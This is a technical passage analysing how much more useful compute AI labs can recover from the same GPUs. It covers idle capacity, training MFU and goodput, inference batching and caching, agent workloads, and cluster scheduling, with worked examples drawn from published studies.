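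A better arrangement is to keep the option of using a chip without leaving it idle. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) describes Alibaba's mechanism for this, called Standby. A high-priority user can release its GPUs, leave its software in place, and reclaim the GPUs when needed. This only works if the user trusts Alibaba to remove whoever has been using them in the meantime.

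### Waste inside the organisation

Many chips are idle for reasons unrelated to the market, such as fixed quotas. *DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a university cluster of 219 GPUs that its managers had divided into 12 parts, each with a fixed monthly quota. Over one week, average GPU utilisation was about 20%, yet short jobs, most of which needed less than 30 minutes, waited a median of 47 minutes to start. Part of the wait came from serving jobs in order of arrival, which left short jobs stuck behind long ones. But groups also reached their quota limits during the day while GPUs elsewhere in the cluster were free, because the monthly quotas didn't adjust to hourly changes in demand.

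Chips also sit idle because the team that requests capacity usually isn't the one that pays the cloud bill, Ray explains, so nobody goes back to trim an inflated request. Automatic scaling software then treats that request as real demand and rents more machines. In one cluster that Ray describes, 31 copies of a program sat idle for 22 hours a day. Charging teams internally for chips would give them a reason to give up those they aren't using, though a team that fears it won't get its chips back may still prefer to pay.

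Chips also sit idle while they wait for data. If storage delivers training data at half the speed at which the GPUs can process it, the GPUs do nothing half the time, and buying more of them doesn't help. Some firms, according to 机器之心, bought GPUs in a panic about the shortage and then found they had neither the projects nor the engineering skills to keep them busy.

Even a well-run company can lose track of jobs that never start properly. Zhang and Liao examined about 40 million job records from Alibaba and found that 53% of the jobs were assigned to a machine with enough GPUs but never became ready to compute. Among training jobs, 92% became ready, compared with 42% of offline inference jobs, which process requests in bulk. These are shares of jobs, not GPU time, so the share of GPU time lost could be far smaller than 53%.

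### Which idle capacity is recoverable?

To work out how much idle time could do useful work, an owner can start with all of it and subtract what has to stay free:

recoverable chip-hours = idle chip-hours − reserve for delays and failures − time to start and clear borrowed work − hours that no suitable job can use

To be suitable, a job must run on the idle chips, comply with the owner's contracts and security rules, and be able to stop as soon as the owner needs the chips. It must also be worth more than the electricity and staff time it uses and the disruption it causes. The following three cases use invented numbers.

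For example, a chatbot might have a load of 900 chips in the evening and 225 at night. By the staffing rule with β = 2, it needs 960 chips in the evening and 255 at night, so 705 are free for eight hours. If starting and clearing other work takes an hour in total, the owner recovers 4,935 chip-hours a night, or about 21% of the fleet's daily capacity. The owner can use them for its own research experiments if those experiments save their progress and can stop within minutes. Running its own work also avoids most security problems. A chatbot with users on every continent would have a smaller dip at night and less to recover.

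A company that has reserved 64 GPUs but has no work for them for 90 days could sublet them. If it takes them back a week early to be safe, it recovers 83 of the 90 days, or 92% of the idle time. This is technically easy, but the contract may not allow subletting, and the company may have nobody with time to arrange it. SemiAnalysis has heard of customers dividing up their clusters and subletting them.

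The training run with 1,000 servers and 20 spares has 480 idle server-hours a day that could be lent out for other work. Suppose four servers fail each day and clearing other work off a spare takes five minutes. Each failure then holds up 1,000 servers for an extra five minutes, which wastes 83 server-hours. Four failures waste 333, so lending out the spares gains only 147 server-hours a day. With six failures a day, lending them out would lose 20. If the spares can be cleared in one minute, the gain at four failures a day rises to 413 server-hours, which is still less than 2% of what the training run uses.

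## How much more can a training run get from the same chips?

A training run loses much more compute on its working chips than on its idle spares. Some problems slow every step, and others stop the run altogether.

### Working out MFU

For a dense model, a good approximation is

MFU = (6 × parameters × training tokens) ÷ (chips × peak speed × time)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the 6 in the formula. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The program then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with each other, so it undercounts slightly, and by more for long texts.

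Apertus, an open Swiss model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula. *Apertus* (2025) reports a fuller count of 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations and a training run of about 6 million GPU-hours. The chips have the same peak speed as the H100, 989 trillion operations a second, so at full speed they would have done 2.14 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. The MFU is therefore 29% by the formula and 32% by the fuller count.

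The 6 million GPU-hours leave out failures, downtime and loading the model. The Apertus team estimates that a run with overheads would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. On that basis, MFU is only 21%. A lab can raise MFU by making each step faster or by losing fewer hours between steps.

### Making each step faster

In each training step, the chips process a batch of data, compute corrections to the parameters, combine those corrections and apply them. *MegaScale* (2024), from TikTok's owner ByteDance, is the classic account of speeding this up. ByteDance's engineers started with Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open-source training software, and added one change at a time on 256 GPUs, raising MFU from 47.7% to 65.3%. On 12,288 GPUs, MFU rose from 41.2% to 55.2%, which is 34% more training from the same chips.

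Waiting for data was a small part of this. ByteDance's software prepares the next batch while the GPUs are still combining corrections from the last one, and reads the data once per machine instead of once per GPU. Together with other minor fixes, this added 1.1 percentage points. The problem can be worse for models that learn from many kinds of data. *MegaScale-Data* (2025) explains that their heavier preprocessing requires many more processors and much more memory to keep the GPUs supplied. These delays are also easy to overlook. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that a model of GPU performance sometimes overestimated it, partly because the model couldn't account for them.

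Chips lose more time to communicating with each other. The main remedy is to send results in the background while the chips compute something else, which added 6.2 points in ByteDance's test. This overlap is hard to get right. In the Beam run, one kernel occupied so much of each GPU that the communication programs could not run alongside it. Replacing that kernel cut the time per step by 10%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

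Mixture-of-experts models send extra traffic between chips because the parameters a token needs may be on another chip. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that, without optimisation, this traffic can take up to 60% of training time in DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model of this type. Newer racks join 72 GPUs with very fast links, so engineers can keep the traffic inside one rack. When Nvidia did this, the main bottleneck moved to the CPUs, which couldn't start programs on the GPUs fast enough. The relief may be temporary, because *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) points out that Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, raises 8-bit speed by a factor of 3.5 over the current GB300 but the speed of links within a rack by a factor of only 1.67.

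### Gaps in the pipeline

A model too large for one server can be split by layers across groups of chips. The first group runs the first layers and passes its results to the next group. The last group is idle at the start of each step, and the first group is idle at the end.

Suppose there are P stages and the batch is cut into M equal pieces. The last piece leaves the pipeline after M + P − 1 turns, but each stage works for only M of them, so

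share of time idle = (P − 1) ÷ (M + P − 1)

With 16 stages, the chips are idle 48% of the time if the batch is split into 16 pieces and 19% if it is split into 64. But a lab can't enlarge the batch indefinitely, because beyond some size the model learns less from each token. If the lab adds chips but keeps the batch the same size, each pipeline gets a smaller share of the batch. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that MFU fell from 43% to 41% for this reason when Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 H100s for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

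Meta reduced the gaps by interleaving. Each chip handles several small groups of layers from different parts of the model instead of one large block, so work reaches the last chip sooner. With V groups per chip, the idle time is (P − 1) ÷ (V × M) of the working time. For 16 stages, 16 pieces and four groups, that is 23% of the working time, or 19% of the total, the same as with four times as many pieces. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reported that interleaving can raise throughput by more than 10%. But interleaving requires more communication, and it doesn't always raise throughput. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that it halved throughput while the Apertus team was training its next 70-billion-parameter model on long texts, so the team turned it off for that stage.

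### Slow machines

A slow machine delays the rest of the run, much as a broken one does. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) used records of training jobs at ByteDance to simulate how fast the jobs would have run without slow workers. Slow workers wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours, and at least 45% of the GPU-hours in each of the worst 1% of jobs. In jobs that slowed more than threefold, fewer than 3% of the workers caused the delay.

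The 10.4% is an upper limit on what a lab could recover, since no cluster runs perfectly evenly. The MegaScale engineers found machines that took about 10% longer than the rest to do the same computation, but removing them raised MFU by only about 0.7%. They gained more stability by fixing their code. Each machine was pausing at a different moment to free unused memory, and the others had to wait. Beam's engineers avoid this by making all the machines free memory together every 50 steps. They also grade the servers in each rack and give the best 16 of 18 to the main job, while the other two do less urgent work and serve as spares.

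### Failures and repeated work

Llama 3's training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, yet Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Meta's engineers now lose only 3% to 5% of GPU time to failures at 32,000 GPUs, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). At 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart after each, which would leave 44% of the time for training.

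Their remedy is to divide the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. If a chip fails, only its group restarts, while the others keep training. The restarted group then copies the model's current state from the other groups and rejoins them. This cuts the stall to three minutes and raises useful time to 80%, so the cluster does 1.8 times as much training.

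That gain depends heavily on the figure of 18 minutes between failures. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers at 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, the same rate at 100,000 GPUs would mean one failure every 50 minutes. Ordinary restarts would then leave 80% of the time for training and the new method about 94%, a gain of less than a fifth. Servers may fail more often in larger clusters, but a lab shouldn't count on a gain of 80%. Meta tested the new method's effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs and found no significant harm.

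Each failure also loses the work done since the last checkpoint, which on average is half the interval between checkpoints. At Llama 3's failure rate, hourly checkpoints would waste about 16% of the time, and checkpoints every five minutes just over 1%. Saving used to be too slow to do so often. MegaScale solved this by copying the model's state from the GPUs into ordinary memory, which takes a few seconds, and letting training resume while another program writes the copy to storage. A similar method saved Beam's 7.7-terabyte checkpoints with negligible delay.

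Beam still lost about five of its 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, since its goodput, the share of time that produced lasting progress, was 77%. The cluster spent 1.7 of those five days on other work. The run also restarted 103 times, which took about 0.7 days if each restart lasted the median 9.7 minutes. Most of the remaining 2.6 days probably went on repeated work and a few long outages. For the last fifth of the run, the engineers changed how often they saved checkpoints and improved their alerts and fault detection. Goodput rose from 73% to 92%, which meant 26% more lasting progress per day. That final stretch lasted only 3.4 days, so luck may have helped. But *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance has sustained 97% for three months on 9,600 GPUs, so 92% isn't unrealistic.

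Goodput also doesn't count the compute lost while chips run slowly after a restart. Beam's chips typically needed 50 minutes after each restart to get back to 95% of their normal speed, and 19 times the run crashed again before it had recovered. These slow periods are why the run's average MFU was 18% rather than 21%.

### Lower precision

Like the B200, the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 systems have twice the peak speed with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia trained DeepSeek-V3 at both precisions on 256 of these GPUs.

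| Per GPU | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Measured speed (trillion operations a second) | 857 | 1,048 |
| MFU against its own peak | 34% | 21% |
| Tokens a second | 3,298 | 4,020 |

MFU fell by more than a third even though the chips processed 22% more tokens, because the chips' peak speed doubled but only part of the work got faster. Large matrix multiplications benefit most, and they take up less than half of the running time in DeepSeek-V3, compared with about 70% in the dense Llama 3 model. If work that takes up half the running time runs twice as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job speeds up by a third at most.

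Some researchers avoid this confusion by dividing by the 16-bit peak whatever precision they use. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does this for 4-bit training. The 8-bit run scores 42% by this method, which is a fairer measure of output but not of how busy the arithmetic units are.

The 22% is a real gain only if the model learns as much from each token, so engineers keep the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. Nvidia's benchmark also forced tokens to spread evenly across the experts, which makes it faster than most real runs.

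### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers to problems, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Most of the chips generate answers. In Beam's four-week run on about 10,500 GPUs, between four and five times as many GPUs generated answers as trained the model.

The answers a model writes during training vary enormously in length. In the simplest design, training waits for the whole batch, so most of the chips end up idle while a few finish the longest answers. This final stretch, or tail, can take nearly 50% of the writing time, according to *Seer* (2025). If the tail takes half the time and the chips do a tenth of their normal work during it, keeping them fully busy would make writing about 1.8 times as fast. Buying more chips would hardly shorten the tail, because each long answer would still take as long to write.

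Asynchronous systems keep GPUs busier by starting new answers before the old ones are finished. In the best results reported in *Part II: ROLL Flash* (2025), the ROLL Flash system was 2.24 times as fast as a synchronous system on the same number of GPUs for problems with checkable answers, and 2.72 times as fast for tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

The drawback is that some answers come from an older version of the model than the one in training. *DARTS* (2026) warns that this can make training unstable and the final model worse, and *Seer* notes that many practitioners still prefer to wait for the whole batch. If outdated answers were 10% less useful, a twofold speed-up would be equivalent to only a 1.8-fold one. ROLL Flash limits how outdated an answer may be. *DORA* (2026) proposes running several versions of the model side by side, so that the version that begins a long answer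 can also finish it.

When DeepSeek's engineers sent out new problems a whole batch at a time, their training measurements swung wildly. They then tried waiting for each group of answers to the same problem, but training kept stalling on the longest answer. They settled on a fixed limit on the number of unfinished answers, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that nearly all their reinforcement learning is now asynchronous. This gain is therefore no longer available to DeepSeek, but it is available to labs that still wait for answers to finish before training.

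### What is left to gain

A well-run lab that trains dense models might have an MFU of 40% and a goodput of 95%. If it reaches 45% and 97%, it gets 15% more training from the same chips. A lab that adopts 8-bit arithmetic or asynchronous reinforcement learning for the first time could gain more.

Ordinary labs have much more room to improve. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) covers 608 training jobs by one research group on H100s, with an average MFU of 25% and a standard deviation of 11 points. Suppose a lab has an MFU of 14%, a little above xAI's reported 11%, and a goodput of 75%. Raising its MFU to that group's average and its goodput to 92% would give it 2.2 times as much training from the same chips. MFU can also vary widely within one run. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% but 31% in the best stretches.

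The gains differ so much because the easiest fixes remove the largest losses, and well-run labs have already made them. A bad network setting or a slow server can hold up a whole cluster, whereas gaining the last few percentage points of utilisation may take months of rewriting kernels. Much of the software is free, but using it well takes skill. Nvidia, for example, needed quite different settings to train the same model on H100s and on GB200s. Some low utilisation figures are reasonable, since it isn't worth spending a week of an engineer's time to speed up an eight-GPU experiment that runs overnight.

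Utilisation can fall even at a good lab when it changes its chips or its model. Beam's MFU of 21% in 2026 is far below MegaScale's 55% in 2024, mostly because Beam is a mixture-of-experts model trained on much faster chips, which are harder to keep busy. Beam's run could still have got up to 40% more training from the same chips, without faster code, if it had kept its later goodput of 92% and its steady MFU of 21% throughout.

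## How much more can inference get from the same chips?

A training run always has a full batch of data ready, but an inference server has to work with whatever requests arrive. A chip that processes one request at a time can run all day and still do less than 1% of the arithmetic it could do. Most of the gains in inference come from having each chip process more requests at once.

### Prefill and decode

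A model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores each token's intermediate results in the KV cache. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

In both phases, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. During prefill, it fetches each parameter once and uses it for every token in the prompt, so a long prompt keeps the arithmetic units busy. During decode, it fetches all the parameters again for each new token. Memory speed therefore limits decode and leaves much of the GPU's computing power unused, as Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*.

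An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it needs to do

989 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 295 operations per byte

A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, and processing a token takes two operations per parameter. Decode for one user therefore does one operation per byte read, which uses 0.3% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed. If the chip generates a token for each of 64 users every time it reads the parameters, it does 64 operations per byte and reaches 22% of peak. Prefill on a 1,000-token prompt does 1,000 operations per byte, so it is limited by arithmetic speed.

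The KV cache lowers the decode figures because the chip must also read each user's cache for every token, and it can't use one user's cache for another. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) gives a cache size of 327,680 bytes per token for a model with the published design of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The table applies that figure to eight H100s with 640 gigabytes of memory in total and, like the training formula in the last section, leaves out the arithmetic in attention.

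| Users at once | Context per user | Data read per step | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not counted | 140 GB | 0.3% |
| 64 | Not counted | 140 GB | 22% |
| 64 | 2,000 tokens | 182 GB | 17% |
| 47 | 32,000 tokens | 633 GB | 3.5% |

With 32,000 tokens each, 47 users fill the memory, so the operator can't make up for the slower steps with a bigger batch.

### Larger batches

Early servers processed requests in batches and didn't start a new batch until the longest answer in the current one was finished. A request that needed only a one-word answer held its place in the batch until then. Continuous batching gives each place to a new request as soon as the previous answer is finished.

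*Multi-Bin Batching for Increasing LLM Inference Throughput* (2024) compared the two methods on one A100 running a 3-billion-parameter model, with no delay limit. Continuous batching raised output from 534 to 1,348 tokens a second on requests with artificial lengths, and from 274 to 1,200 on a more realistic set. Something else probably slowed the older method in the second test, where the gain was 4.4-fold. Answers in that set averaged 276 tokens and none exceeded 978, so waiting for the longest one could have cut output by a factor of 3.5 at most. Few operators can still make this gain because, according to *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026), all modern serving systems use continuous batching.

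With continuous batching, the server has to read the prompt of each new request that joins, which can stall everyone else's answers. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (2024) describes this problem. Sarathi-Serve splits long prompts into pieces and reads one piece in each step while the other answers continue. *Beyond Binary Priorities* credits Sarathi-Serve with up to 5.6 times the serving capacity for models split into a pipeline.

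Memory also limits the size of a batch. Older systems reserved one unbroken block of memory for each request, large enough for the longest answer allowed. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20% to 38% of the cache memory in such systems held useful data. In their example, a 13-billion-parameter model runs on a 40-gigabyte A100, leaving room to cache about 15,700 tokens. The server can fit seven requests if it reserves 2,048 tokens for each, but 31 if it reserves only the 500 tokens that each might actually use.

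"Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention" introduces vLLM, a system that allocates memory in blocks of 16 tokens as an answer grows and keeps a table of where each block is. On real chatbot conversations, vLLM handled 2.7 to 8 times as many requests, at a similar delay per token, as Orca, a system that uses continuous batching but reserves memory for the longest possible answer. Orca wasn't public, so vLLM's developers wrote their own version for the comparison. Against an idealised Orca that knew the length of every answer in advance, vLLM handled 1.7 to 2.7 times as many requests. The largest reported gain, 22-fold, is over a system with neither continuous batching nor paged memory, so it is a poor guide to what a current server could still gain.

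### Reading the same text only once

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions or the earlier turns of a conversation. Prefix caching keeps the KV cache for that text so the server doesn't have to process it again. Kwon and colleagues tested this on translation requests. With 80 shared tokens, throughput was 1.67 times that of the idealised Orca, and with 341 shared tokens it was 3.58 times. They judged throughput by how many requests each system could handle before delays rose sharply, without setting a fixed limit on delay.

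DeepSeek's service processed 608 billion input tokens in one day in early 2025 and took 56% of them from a cache on disk, so its chips had to process fewer than half, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). Like other savings in arithmetic, caching doesn't show up as higher MFU. It doesn't shorten decode either. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) found that decode usually takes up most of a request's time, based on a record of 6.12 billion requests to a platform that hosts thousands of models.

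### Separate machines for the two phases

Many operators now run prefill and decode on different machines and send the KV cache from one to the other. This stops long prompts from interrupting other people's answers and lets engineers tune each group of machines for its phase. *DistServe* (2024) reports up to 7.4 times lower cost per query than running both phases on the same machines, while meeting its delay targets.

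LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports up to five times the output on 96 H100s, compared with slicing every layer of the model across the chips. Separating the prefill and decode phases presumably accounts for only part of that gain, because the engineers also spread the experts of DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model over many more chips, so that each expert had more tokens to process together.

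*Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025) found that separation also makes users wait longer for the first token, because only some of the machines can read prompts and so prompts queue for longer. *Tropical* (2026) found that short prompts get a faster first token when the phases share machines, but that with long contexts the later tokens come faster when the phases are separated. An operator with mostly short prompts may therefore gain nothing from separation.

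The delay limit an operator chooses can matter more than any of this. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* measured 74 tokens a second per GPU when each user had to receive 50 tokens a second, and 1,376 in the highest-throughput configuration it tested. The two figures may come from different kinds of request, so the ratio of about 18 is only a rough guide. Still, an operator who can accept slower answers can get much more output from the same chips.

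Software for a new model can also start out very inefficient. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a 100-fold improvement on AMD's chips within 26 days of the model's release. Most of that gain came from fixing a very poor start, so similar gains are unlikely on a mature system.

### Models that few people use

A chip can't process requests for different models in the same batch, so unpopular models waste a lot of capacity. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Peking University and Alibaba, reports that 94% of the 779 models on Alibaba's Model Studio received 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs.

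One remedy is to keep several models on each GPU. But Alibaba's models average 25 gigabytes, so an 80-gigabyte GPU has room for only two or three. Models that run at the same time also slow each other down. On one consumer GPU, language models lost 8% of their speed and image models lost 17% to 24% (Ennouri and Ha, 2026, *MeanField Surrogate Modeling for Scalable Runtime Scheduling of Concurrent Heterogeneous AI Inference*).

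Another remedy is to load a model when a request arrives and remove it when the answer is finished. The trouble is that answers take a long time. If requests for a model arrive at random, λ per second on average, and each takes T seconds, then

share of time the model is in use = 1 − e^(−λT)

One of Alibaba's unpopular models typically gets a request every 27 seconds and takes about 17 seconds to answer it. Each model is in use 46% of the time, so 100 of them need about 46 GPUs, even though each GPU does very little work.

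Aegaeon switches a GPU between models in the middle of an answer. The GPU generates some tokens for one user, moves that user's cache out of its memory, loads another model, and returns before the first user runs out of text to read. Suppose the GPU takes 25 milliseconds to generate a token and the user needs one every 100 milliseconds. In one second, the GPU generates 40 tokens, which last the user four seconds and leave three seconds for other models. A switch can take tens of seconds without optimisation, but Xiang and colleagues got it below one second, mainly by keeping the serving program running and fetching the next model in advance.

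In Aegaeon's tests, ten decode GPUs served up to 70 models, with at least 90% of tokens arriving within limits of 10 seconds for the first token and 100 milliseconds for each later one. Aegaeon reports this as seven models per GPU, but the test also used six GPUs for prefill, so the figure across all 16 is about four. Under tighter limits of 2 seconds and 20 milliseconds, Aegaeon no longer did better than a system that keeps two models on each GPU.

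Alibaba then used Aegaeon for 47 real models, which had been running on 1,192 of Nvidia's H20 GPUs. With Aegaeon they needed 213, or 82% fewer, and the team saw no breaches of the delay limits over 70 hours.

Much of that saving may have come from sharing spare capacity. Of the 47 models, 28 need one GPU each and 19 need four, so one copy of every model takes only 104 GPUs. The old fleet had more than eleven times that many, and even the new one had twice as many. Alibaba keeps extra capacity for peaks and failures, and Aegaeon lets the models share it. GPU utilisation rose to 48%, from between 13% and 34% on the servers the team compared. Utilisation rose by a smaller factor than the number of GPUs fell, perhaps because merging copies of the same model also made batches fuller.

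The 82% saving doesn't apply to popular models, which get enough requests to fill their batches and leave few gaps for another model to use. A GPU serving a popular model can handle several requests a second, compared with fewer than 0.2 for an unpopular one. If Alibaba saved 82% on all of its unpopular models, it would free about 14.5% of the fleet, enough for roughly 17% more work. That would still be a good gain from a software change. Other companies could benefit too, since Nixon and colleagues found many models with only occasional requests among the 9,174 on the platform they studied.

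### Quiet hours and work that can wait

Demand for popular models falls at night. DeepSeek uses all its inference machines to serve customers during the day and moves some to research and training at night, according to its 2025 disclosure, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that the service used 278 machines at its peak and 226.75 on average over 24 hours in late February 2025. Each machine has eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

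If DeepSeek had kept all 278 machines on customer requests around the clock, 18% of their time would have been spare, or about 9,800 GPU-hours a day. That share is close to the 21% in the earlier invented chatbot example. The real gain is somewhat smaller because moving machines to other work takes time. The figures also cover a single day, which may not be typical.

A company that does no research can instead sell its spare capacity in quiet hours. In 2024, OpenAI and then Anthropic began charging half price for batches of requests that can wait up to 24 hours, such as sorting a large archive of documents. This work can run at night, and because no user is watching the output appear, the server can process very many requests at once. If dropping the speed requirement raises output per GPU by anything like the factor SemiAnalysis measured, half price could still be very profitable. There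 is no good public figure for how much work these discounts have moved.

DeepSeek now also varies its prices for ordinary customers by time of day. In July 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported that DeepSeek would double its prices between 9 am and noon and between 2 pm and 6 pm Beijing time, for "better distribution of resources". Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026) reports that, from 16 August, a million output tokens cost $1.32 in those hours and half as much at other times. The Standard reports that DeepSeek then made weekends off-peak too, which leaves 35 peak hours in a 168-hour week.

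If daytime use fell, it would be hard to tell whether customers had moved their work to the night or given it up, because the new peak price was more than four times the old price and even the off-peak price was more than double it. Customers who move to the night take up machines that DeepSeek's researchers would otherwise have used, so the company can't count both gains in full.

### Agents, long contexts and pauses

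An AI agent calls the model many times for one task and runs tools, such as web searches or programs, between calls. In the coding sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) recorded, the median call had about 119,000 tokens of earlier context, 875 new tokens and 214 tokens of output. Without prefix caching, which lets the server reuse its work on earlier context, the server would have to process about 137 times as many input tokens for such a call. In these sessions, 95.7% of the input came from the cache. Providers charge about a tenth as much for cached tokens, so the developers' input cost about a seventh of what it would have cost without caching.

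The bottleneck then moves from arithmetic to fetching the cache. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose calls averaged 32,700 tokens of context and 429 new tokens. It estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 has to load about 22 gigabytes of cache for every 10¹⁵ operations on such calls. A server with eight chips as fast as the H100 could do nearly 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, but its storage link delivers at most 50 gigabytes a second, enough for 2.3 × 10¹⁵ operations. So the prefill chips can't get past 29% of their 16-bit peak, however good their software is.

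Meanwhile, the storage links on the decode machines are mostly idle. DualPath loads part of the cache through them and passes it to the prefill machines over the faster network between chips. Compared with DeepSeek's own system without this change, throughput rose by a factor of up to 1.87 for work with no delay limit, and by a factor of 1.96 on average for live requests served within their delay limits. In a cluster with equal numbers of prefill and decode machines, using both sets of links doubles the available bandwidth, so this method can raise throughput little further.

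Agents also pause while they wait for tools to finish. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent applications, and in five of them tools caused at least as much of the delay as the model. A company that reserves GPUs for one such agent will leave them idle for much of each task. A shared service can work on other users' requests during the pause, but the agent's cache still takes up memory that those requests could use.

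Arya and colleagues measured this in Microsoft's Deep Research agent, which made 17 million model calls in eight days. The model was running for only 5.6% of the time the service would have to keep the caches. Keeping the caches of all open sessions in GPU memory would take about 502 terabytes at the busiest moment, as much memory as 6,300 H100s have. That estimate uses Llama 2's cache size because Microsoft's models are confidential, so the true figure could be quite different.

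Operators don't need to keep every cache. In a simulation with the same records, dropping caches after an hour without use cut the memory needed to 141 terabytes and raised the share of calls that had to reprocess their context only from 4.1% to 4.5%. With a tenth of the memory needed in the busiest hour, 63% of calls had to reprocess their context if the server discarded the least recently used caches. Compressing those caches to 4-bit numbers instead cut this to 13.6%. The records contained no text, so the simulation couldn't show whether compression made the answers worse.

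*TripleKV* (2026) instead moves a waiting agent's cache to ordinary memory or disk and brings it back just before the agent needs it. Some tools run for 100 seconds or more, which leaves plenty of time to fetch the cache, though the server has to predict when the tool will finish.

Caches also make it harder to spread work across machines. In Microsoft's service, 89% of an agent's context came from the cache when its next call went to the same running copy of the model, but only 29% did when the call went to another copy in the same region. An operator that pools machines to need fewer spares may therefore have to use some of the capacity it saves to process the same text again. Nixon and colleagues found the opposite problem on their platform, where sending related requests to the same machine left some machines with too much work and others with too little.

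## How much can cluster scheduling recover?

A scheduler is the program that decides which job runs on which chips, and when. A better scheduler mostly finds work for chips that have no job, which raises the allocation rate, whereas better training and inference software gets more out of chips that are already assigned one.

### Why free chips can't always be used

Schedulers give a large training job either all its chips at once or none (gang scheduling), so large jobs tend to wait longer than small ones. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied an Alibaba cluster of 10,365 GPUs, where jobs needing eight GPUs waited a median of 4.8 hours, 2.7 times as long as jobs needing one.

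A job may have to wait even when enough chips are free. Suppose a cluster has four machines with eight chips each, and every machine is running three two-chip jobs. That leaves eight chips free, two on each machine. A job that needs eight chips on one machine can't start, although a quarter of the cluster is idle. This scattering of free chips is called fragmentation.

The job could use two chips on each machine, but its chips would then have to exchange results over the slower network between machines. Distance also matters for jobs too big for one machine. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed six months of records from a larger Alibaba cluster, with 155,410 GPUs shared by 81 departments. Chips connected to the same network switch had 27% more bandwidth for combining results than chips spread over several switches, so users often insist on a single switch.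 The cluster had enough free H20s to start 32 jobs of 128 GPUs each, but only 17 if each job had to stay on one switch. For A100s, the number fell from eight to zero.

A machine can also have free GPUs but too few free CPU cores for a job to use them. For a job that needed eight GPUs and 128 cores, 28% of Alibaba's idle GPUs were unusable because they were scattered across machines or their machines had too few free cores. For a job that needed one GPU and eight cores, the share was 5%.

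Users add to the problem by asking for more than they need. Nvidia found jobs on its own research clusters that reserved every GPU in a machine but used only some. Alibaba's users reserve extra GPUs for busy hours and failures. More than 99% of their jobs also specify a particular GPU model, so they can't use a free GPU of another model.

### What a scheduler can do about it

The simplest remedy is backfilling, running small jobs in the gaps while a large one waits. Suppose the three jobs on one of the four machines will finish within two hours. The scheduler can reserve that machine for the eight-chip job and use its two free chips for short jobs until then. If a short job overruns, the large one starts late. Without the reservation, a steady stream of small jobs could keep the large one waiting indefinitely.

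Preemption means stopping a low-priority job so that a more urgent one can have its chips. Owners can then fill their spare chips without making urgent work wait long. The interrupted job later restarts from its last checkpoint, so

work lost = chips × time since the last checkpoint

Suppose an urgent job needs eight GPUs. One machine is running an eight-GPU job that saved its progress 10 minutes ago, so stopping it would waste 80 GPU-minutes. Another is running two four-GPU jobs that saved their progress 5 and 30 minutes ago, so stopping both would waste 140 GPU-minutes. Alibaba's scheduler chooses the machine with the smaller loss. It also tries to keep low-priority jobs off machines where interruptions are common. Li and colleagues report that these two rules together cut the time low-priority jobs take to finish by 24%, compared with choosing which jobs to stop at random and ignoring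 past interruptions. Urgent jobs wait an average of 13 seconds for the jobs they replace to shut down.

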